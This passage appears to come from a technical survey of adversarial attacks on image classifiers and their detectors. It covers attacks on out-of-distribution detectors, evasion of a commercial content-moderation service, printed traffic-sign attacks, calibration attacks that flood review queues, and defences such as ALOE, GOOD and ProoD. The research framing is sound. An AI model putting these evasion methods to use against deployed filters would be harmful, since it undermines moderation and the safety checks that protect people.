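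Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them, and their vulnerability to adversarial examples mostly rose as a result. The effect also ran the other way, since making the networks more robust through adversarial training reduced the packing.

For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change only the robustness, and had to infer superposition, the packing of overlapping features, indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. These described adversarially trained networks more accurately than standard ones, which suggests less overlap. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered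 ones. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute, and that they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition.

If they are right, an adversarial example is unusual in how it combines many weakly active features, which may not be visible in the pixels. The alterations in the false-label experiment could then be activating mixtures of features that really are useful for recognising cats.

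### Abstention under each account

If adversarial examples leave the data manifold, abstaining on unfamiliar inputs is a sensible defence, but the model's own confidence is a poor test of unfamiliarity. Training determines that confidence on the manifold but barely constrains it in thousands of other directions. Teaching a network to be uncertain about noise does not solve this problem, since networks trained that way with ACET detected adversarial examples at close to chance level. The system needs a separate measure of distance from the data, and an attacker can target that too. Athalye and colleagues found that one such measure, based on distances between neighbouring inputs, missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about it.

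Measures that rely on detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot catch on-manifold errors, because those inputs are not unfamiliar. The results of Kindermans and Staats are mildly encouraging, because the errors left after noise training were mostly ambiguous cases, which a careful system should pass to a person anyway. Abstention helps little with Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, because the errors occur at typical points, and lowering the error rate only slowly increases the distance from a typical point to the nearest error.

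Confidence thresholds would be less useful if the fragile-features account is right. If an alteration adds real statistical evidence for the wrong class, high confidence in that class is consistent with what the model learned, and a better-calibrated model of the same kind would be confident too. Fixing this would require training that discourages the use of fragile features.

The noise account suggests instead classifying many noisy copies of an image and abstaining if the answers disagree. This would catch an attacker who stops just past the boundary. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ and a flat boundary, an image 0.1 past the boundary still gets the right answer on 16% of noisy copies. But an attacker with a budget of 1.74 who needs only 0.23 to reach the boundary can go another 1.5 beyond it, which is 15 standard deviations. If the wrong region extends that far, all the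 copies will get the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that wrong answers persist over long stretches, so the noise has to be large relative to the attacker's budget, which also makes ordinary photographs harder to classify.

Superposition suggests that a count of active features could serve as a warning signal. The PGD attack that raised this count by a factor of 2.8 was designed only to change the answer, so the result is little evidence about an attacker who also tries to keep the count low. Salvatore and colleagues' samples show that a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 excludes little. In a standard network, a search that starts from almost any noise image can find an image that passes the threshold for any of the ten classes.

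## Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar inputs, from 2019

A detector computes its score from pixel values, so an attacker can search for small changes that raise or lower the score. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each from driving. In an outlier attack, someone alters a mailbox so that the detector accepts it as familiar, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, someone alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car does not stop.

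An attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter an image of an unfamiliar object, such as a mailbox, so that the detector scores it as more familiar, or to alter an image of a familiar object, such as a stop sign, so that it scores as less familiar. If the detector is a confidence threshold, the attacker raises the largest class probability for the mailbox and makes the class probabilities more equal for the stop sign.

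Very small changes to images can defeat these detectors. Chen and colleagues attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, taking ten steps and changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of the confidence threshold fell from 0.92 to 0.10, and that of ODIN fell from 0.94 to 0.28.

### Starting from an unfamiliar image

Sehwag and colleagues had studied the outlier attack a year earlier, on 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, they took starting images from five other sources, including random noise and photographs from the internet. They had full access to the networks and usually searched for a change to each image that would make the network confident in a randomly chosen class.

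They tested two detectors on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, and the other used a network trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes for synthetic images near the edge of the training data. Both caught roughly 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images. Because both rely on low confidence to spot such images, an attack that produces high confidence also evades them. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector missed, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images.

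| Starting images | ODIN, budget 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Retrained network, 8/255 | Retrained network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN's success on noise depended on the network. With a different CIFAR-10 network, it missed close to 100% of the altered noise images.

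The retrained network probably isn't much safer, though it appears to be. Sehwag and colleagues found that its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when they put no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the detector would accept 95% of the time. The search had therefore failed to find existing changes that would fool the detector. They suspected that the network's gradients gave the search too little information.

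Adversarial training didn't solve the problem either. The next table shows how often the attack made networks with two kinds of robust training predict the class the attacker picked at random. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the error under attack.

| Network | Starting from familiar images | Starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1.5% | 100% |
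| MNIST, certified training | 0.6% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 22.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 15.1% | 29.1% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks that started from noise were almost four times as effective as attacks that started from a familiar photograph. The gap was far larger on MNIST. The certificates cover only small changes to familiar images, so these results do not contradict them.

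One likely reason for the gap is that a photograph of a truck already contains strong evidence for "truck", which the attacker has to overcome. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.52 on unaltered noise. Most of the advantage of starting from noise disappeared when the attacker had to reach the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, with success rates of 7.1% from noise and 5.1% from familiar photographs.

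### A moderation service and printed signs

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service run by Clarifai. The service gives an image a confidence score for each of five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. The researchers could not see inside the model, so they estimated its gradient from how the scores changed between queries. They started from 30 images (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and random noise) that the service had labelled safe. For each of the other four classes, they altered every image so that the service assigned it to that class, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7.

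An attacker could use this to overload a platform's reviewers by uploading thousands of harmless images from many fake accounts that the model confidently labels explicit. Raising the confidence threshold for human review would not help much if the attacker could also raise the model's confidence.

The traffic-sign attacks worked on printed images. The researchers altered logos and made custom signs that a classifier with 98.5% test accuracy recognised as particular traffic signs. They randomly varied lighting, angle and size during the search so that the signs would work outdoors. The classifier assigned the custom signs to the intended class 95.2% of the time. The search could change the colours of these signs by any amount within a fixed area, because a sign that belongs to no class has no original appearance to preserve.

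### Density models

Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one class over the others, which is only indirectly related to whether the input is familiar. A more direct approach is to train a generative model on the familiar images and reject any input to which it assigns a low probability density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this can fail even without an attacker.

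They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 photographs and then measured the density it gave to other images. They reported the results in bits per dimension,

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39, although the model had never seen a house number. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical familiar photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise preferred handwritten digits, at 1.83 against 2.96. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, including PixelCNN, the kind that PixelDefend used to measure whether adversarial examples were improbable.

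An image can have high density under a model without being typical of the model's samples. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every random sample lies about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about $e^{1536}$. An image that varies less than the training images can lie closer to the centre and get a higher density than any of them. For one restricted family of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference in density between the two datasets to the datasets' means and variances and the curvature of the model. This also fits their finding that the effect is asymmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

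An attacker facing a detector that rejects low-density images would therefore not need to alter a house number at all.

### Large pretrained models

By 2021, large models had made detection much more accurate. One hard test uses CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10, which has similar-looking photographs of different classes, as the unfamiliar data. People reach an AUROC of about 0.96 on this test. A Vision Transformer, an image model based on attention, reached 0.98 after pretraining on a very large collection of photographs.

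The best detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a network's internal values are. If $z$ is the vector of values entering the last layer, one fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$d_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k).$$

An input is unfamiliar if it is far from every class. The relative version of this measure subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes, which reduces the weight of features that are unusual for every class.

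In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked each of these detectors by following the gradient of its own score, so the attacks were adaptive. The table gives the AUROC before and after changing each pixel value in 128 unfamiliar images by at most 1/255.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
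| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Relative distance, average of two models | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.95 | Below 0.10 |

The CLIP-based detector needs no training on the familiar images. It compares an image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes, and scores the image by how much better the best familiar name matches than the unfamiliar names do. This detector was the easiest to fool, which fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that CLIP can give very high scores to noise.

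Using the relative distance and averaging two models both helped, but Fort's attack used only 30 gradient steps, and a stronger search could lower these figures further. The relative distance also helped less on an easier task, telling CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers, where its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.43.

Image size had a larger effect than either defence. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the system enlarges the small CIFAR photographs first. When Fort altered the enlarged image, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.41, but when he altered the original 32 by 32 image, it fell only to 0.93. The enlarged image has 442,368 pixel values to adjust instead of 3,072, and by Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The smaller size protects a system only if the attacker has to submit small images, and most modern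 systems accept large ones.

### Training on worst-case outliers

Hein and colleagues' method, ACET, searched near each sample of noise for the image the network was most confident about, then trained the network to be uncertain about that image. Sehwag and colleagues used real photographs of other things instead of noise. They added a "none of these" class and trained it on 5,000 altered images from ImageNet, which cut the success rate of attacks starting from ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on 5,000 VOC12 photographs instead cut that rate to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a source the network had not trained on. With one outside source, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell by at most one percentage point.

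Chen and colleagues used a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and trained against inlier attacks as well. Their method, ALOE, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(u+\delta)\Bigr],$$

where $u$ is an outside image. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second is smallest when all $K$ classes get equal probability, even at the most damaging point near $u$. Leaving out both searches gives outlier exposure, a standard method that trains on the outside images as they are.

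The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, with a confidence threshold as the detector. The last two columns are for attacks in both directions.

| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Unfamiliar images accepted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 | 0.10 | 99.98% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 | 99.99% |
| Adversarial training only | 0.87 | 0.67 | 98.4% |
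| Adversarial training and outlier exposure | 0.98 | 0.78 | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 0.98 | 0.91 | 54.0% |

Outlier exposure alone gave almost no protection against an attacker, though it scored very well on unaltered images. ALOE did much better but still accepted more than half of the altered unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC under attack was only 0.61. The attack was adaptive because it targeted the confidence score, but it was weak because it used only ten steps and the same tiny perturbation limit, 1/255, that the networks had trained against.

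Stronger attacks broke two similar defences, ACET and ATOM. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested both in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. ATOM is a later method from the five researchers who designed ALOE. Meinke and colleagues retrained both defences on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.24 and ACET's from 0.99 to 0.05. The versions released by the original researchers did even worse. Meinke and colleagues did not test ALOE.

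These defences are hard to evaluate because they train the network to give equal probabilities all around an unfamiliar image. If the network learns this, its gradient there can be exactly zero, so a standard attack stops at its starting point and the defence looks perfect. Meinke and colleagues started their searches from several points around each image, including a version with reduced contrast, and added an attack that uses no gradients. A year earlier, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein had measured ACET's AUROC under attack as 0.88 on house numbers, though with a different network and different outside images.

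### Bounding confidence over a neighbourhood

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted a guarantee that does not depend on how well anyone searches for image changes that raise the network's confidence. Their method, GOOD, computes an upper limit on that confidence over every permitted change to an unfamiliar image, and trains the network to lower that limit.

The calculation, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. It starts with $x - \varepsilon$ and $x + \varepsilon$. For a layer with weights $W$, constants $b$ and ReLU function $\sigma$, the new limits are

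$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\bigl(W_+ \overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_- \underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\bigr), \qquad \underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\bigl(W_+ \underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_- \overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\bigr),$$

where $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$ from pixel values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. The largest possible result is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$, and the smallest is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

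At the last layer, GOOD computes an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of each class $k$ can lead that of each class $l$. The confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no class can lead another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed $1/(1 + 9e^{-1}) = 0.23$.

The limits are always valid but can be far too wide. If two units both compute $2a - b$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks.

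Limiting confidence on outside images also reduces detection of unaltered images when the familiar and outside images overlap. The outside collection included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, applying the limit to every outside image gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.54 but lowered the ordinary AUROC to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for a standard network. Applying it to only the easiest 80% gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.42 and an ordinary AUROC of 0.86. For a network trained on house numbers, which look very different from most photographs, the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.98, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

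Meinke and colleagues avoided most of the loss by separating the two tasks. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier and a small second network that estimates $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, the probability that an input is familiar. It combines them as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\bigr).$$

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, whatever the attacker does to it, so

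$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} p(y \mid x') \leq \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} p(\text{in} \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}.$$

Only the small network needs interval bounds. With ten classes, if $p(\text{in} \mid x')$ cannot exceed 0.2, the final confidence cannot exceed 0.28. In the cases the researchers checked, a constraint on the small network's last layer also makes the confidence fall to $1/K$ far from the data. Ordinary ReLU networks cannot do this.

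The table gives results from Meinke and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a budget of 0.01. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
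| ProoD's small network alone | Not a classifier | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

ProoD accepts a weaker guarantee to preserve its accuracy and its detection performance on unaltered images. The small network alone gives familiar photographs too low a probability of being familiar, so the researchers multiply its odds of "familiar" by $e^3$, or about 20, before combining it with the classifier. In the earlier example, this raises the limit on the network's probability of "familiar" from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on the final confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

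A guaranteed AUROC of 0.53 is also of little use for setting a threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee on the share of altered unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The guarantees cover only small changes to unfamiliar images, so they do not prevent inlier attacks or ordinary adversarial examples.

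### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect an altered photograph than to classify it correctly. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon/2$, with at least the same robust accuracy.

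Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. The new classifier receives an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ and runs the detector on it. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses that label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image.

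The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within range. Whatever image $x'$ it finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is correct. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, although that detector may reject some unaltered photographs.

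The result gives a quick check on published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 in $\ell_2$ length. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks, and some had tried adaptive attacks that were apparently too weak. One claim of robustness on MNIST covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class.

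The reduction does not prove these claims false. Searching for an acceptable image is intractable for a deep network, so a good detector could exist without leading to a practical classifier. Tramèr thinks the claims are unlikely to hold for this reason, because the robustness of current classifiers seems limited by data, and nobody knows how to improve it with more computation at test time. A detector can still handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. Certified results match this closely. The best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

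The theorem also does not cover outlier attacks, because it starts from a correctly labelled familiar photograph, and an unfamiliar input such as a mailbox has no correct label. So GOOD could keep 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original tests without contradicting the theorem. Interval bounds that protect the labels of familiar photographs had reduced accuracy to 71.2% at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. But a detector that must also withstand inlier attacks is itself a robust classifier with two classes, familiar and unfamiliar, so it faces the usual difficulty of robust classification.

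### Newer detectors against older attacks

Researchers have since designed many detectors that can be added to a trained network without retraining it. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 such detectors on ordinary adversarial examples. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so they were not adaptive.

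Most of the detectors failed anyway. On ImageNet, with PGD changes of up to 4/255, 12 of the 16 had an AUROC of about 0.05 or less, which means the attack had made the altered photographs look more familiar than almost all unaltered ones. Confidence-based detectors did better against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that changes the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, the confidence threshold had an AUROC of 0.87 against DeepFool and 0.44 against PGD. This is probably because DeepFool's images lie just past the boundary between two classes, where the model's confidence is low.

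The Mahalanobis distance seemed to be an exception, with an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD on ImageNet. Against DeepFool on the same network, it scored 0.49, about chance. Fort's adaptive attack had already reduced a Mahalanobis detector's score from 0.98 to 0.41 with a quarter of the budget. Lorenz and colleagues recommend that designers test at least against standard attacks, and they put adaptive attacks in the last stage of their proposed roadmap. A designer who stopped at the first stage and tested only against PGD could conclude that the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect.

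## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone, from 2020

An attacker does not have to cause a wrong answer. Leaving every answer as it was and changing only the confidence can do as much harm. An operator who checks a model by counting correct answers will see nothing unusual, but any rule that acts on confidence will now pick the wrong cases. (Later attacks do the same to the confidence that language models state in words.)

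In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) give the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is highly confident that the applicant will repay. Some applicants the model expects to repay would default, but its confidence in them is usually lower, so the lender's threshold excludes them. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise the model's confidence in these mistakes and lower its confidence in correct predictions. The model's overall accuracy stays the same, but its accuracy among approved loans falls, and the lender finds out only when borrowers start to default.

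### Reversing the order of confidence

If a system abstains below a confidence threshold, its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, takes one gradient step on each image. If $\kappa(x)$ is the model's confidence in the answer it has chosen, the altered image is

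$$x' = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the step changes the answer, the attack halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If every try changes the answer, it leaves the image unchanged. These changes can be smaller than those in ordinary adversarial examples because the image does not need to cross a class boundary. The attack can also succeed partially, since the ranking gets worse each time a wrong answer ends up with higher confidence than a right one.

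The attacker needs to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a guide, or raising confidence in every "approve" answer, whether or not it is right.

The table gives the AURC for ImageNet networks when the attacker has full access. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. The dropout method runs one network 30 times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is.

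| Source of confidence | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| One MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 |

Two reference points help in reading these figures. If a model has an overall error rate of $e$ and its confidence is random, the AURC is $e$. In the worst case, every wrong answer ranks above every right one. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/c$ at any higher coverage $c$, so the AURC is

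$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right).$$

The ResNet50 has an error rate of 24%, so random confidence would score 0.24 and the worst possible order would score 0.58. The attack made its confidence worse than random with the smaller budget and brought it close to the worst case with the larger one. Another network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 0.553, where the worst possible score was 0.558. Almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong, although 77.7% of all its answers were still right.

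Ensembles gave substantial protection at the smaller budget but little at the larger one, and dropout gave little at either. The smaller budget, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the altered image as a normal file would therefore erase the change, so an attacker would have to feed the exact values into the network. The larger budget is slightly more than one step.

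Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. The attack raised the error rate at the same coverage to 8.29%, which means SelectiveNet accepted nearly all the images it misclassified. It misclassified 6.46% of all images, so accepting every one of them would have given an error rate of 6.46/0.778, or 8.30%.

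The attack also works through substitute models. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet-B0 using only its labels and gradients from ten ResNet50s. Its AURC rose from 0.069 to 0.185 with a perturbation budget of 0.005, and to 0.301 with a budget of 0.05, which is worse than the 0.223 that random confidence would have given.

### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied the effect on calibration. They defined four attacks, all of which keep the model's answer unchanged:

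- The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every input.
- The overconfidence attack raises it on every input.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers it on right answers and raises it on wrong ones.
- The random attack picks a target confidence at random for each input and pushes the model towards it.

Suppose a model answers ten inputs and gets eight right.

| Inputs | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after maximum miscalibration |
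|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 6 to 8 | Right | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Before the attack, all five answers at 0.98 and three of the five at 0.60 are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.01. After the attack, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.68, while accuracy stays at 80%. A system that acts alone when confidence is above 0.90 handles five inputs before the attack and gets them all right. After the attack, it handles two, gets both wrong, and sends the eight correct answers to a person. An attacker could therefore also use this method to flood a review queue.

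The attack could go further. With $K$ classes, the confidence in a right answer can fall almost to $1/K$, and the confidence in a wrong one can rise to 1. For a model with accuracy $q$, the highest possible ECE is therefore

$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

which is 0.92 for this model if it has ten classes.

Obadinma and colleagues tested the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for attacks in which the attacker could only query the model.

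| Model and data | Accuracy | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

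The overconfidence attack raised the ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 0.996, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 would accept nearly all of its mistakes, about 12% of the images. The attack looks almost harmless by ECE here because an accurate model cannot get a high ECE from overconfidence alone. It even improved the transformer's calibration, because the transformer had been slightly underconfident.

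Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. For transformer predictions on CIFAR-100 with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten percentage points took 20 queries on average, while trying to raise it by ten took 884. Much of this difference comes from softmax, since going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the log-odds by 0.8, compared with 2.4 for going from 0.90 to 0.99.

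Detectors of adversarial examples were less reliable against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense, which looks for unusual frequencies in an image, had an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary query-based attack and 0.72 against the maximum miscalibration version. The AUROC of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.998 to 0.89. But when the attacker had full access to a traffic-sign network, SpectralDefense had an AUROC of 0.99 against both kinds of attack.

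An operator could monitor calibration as well as accuracy. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker can exploit this monitoring by disturbing the calibration until the operator takes the model out of service. Monitoring can also miss an attack. In the ten-input example, setting every confidence to 0.80 would make the scores useless but bring the ECE to zero.

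### Recalibration and compression

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The first four rows below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The last is for a larger network from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, no attack | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
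| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| RobustBench network | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

Temperature scaling does not help because it fits its single correction to unaltered images. Training on the calibration attacks worked less well than ordinary adversarial training, though it reduced accuracy less. The RobustBench network's calibration hardly changed under attack, but it was poor to begin with.

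Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, which moves low confidences into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. This lowers the ECE but doesn't necessarily repair the ranking. If it moved the eight right answers in the ten-input example from 0.40 to 0.85 and left the wrong ones at 0.99, the ECE would fall from 0.68 to 0.32. A threshold of 0.90 would still accept only the two wrong answers.

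### Training confidence to fall

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right class everywhere within the perturbation budget. It gives the network no guidance beyond that, and adversarial examples often lie just outside. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train the network to become less confident as the change grows, so that a threshold can reject the altered image. For a change $\delta$ to an image of class $y$, the target probabilities are

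$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \bigl(1 - \lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left\{1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)^{10},$$

where $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the right class. With ten classes, the target for the right class is 1 on the original image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and almost exactly 0.10 at half the budget. The attack used in training looks for the change that makes the network most confident in any wrong class. The other half of each batch consists of unaltered images, which keep their usual labels.

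Training a network to be uncertain at the edge of the budget is meant to keep it uncertain beyond the budget and on types of change it never trained on. Stutz and colleagues tested this with up to seven attacks for each type of change, including attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most damaging result for each image. They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified ordinary images. The table gives error rates among accepted images, except in the last row, which gives the share of altered noise images accepted. Both methods used only changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value in training.

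| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, new method | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
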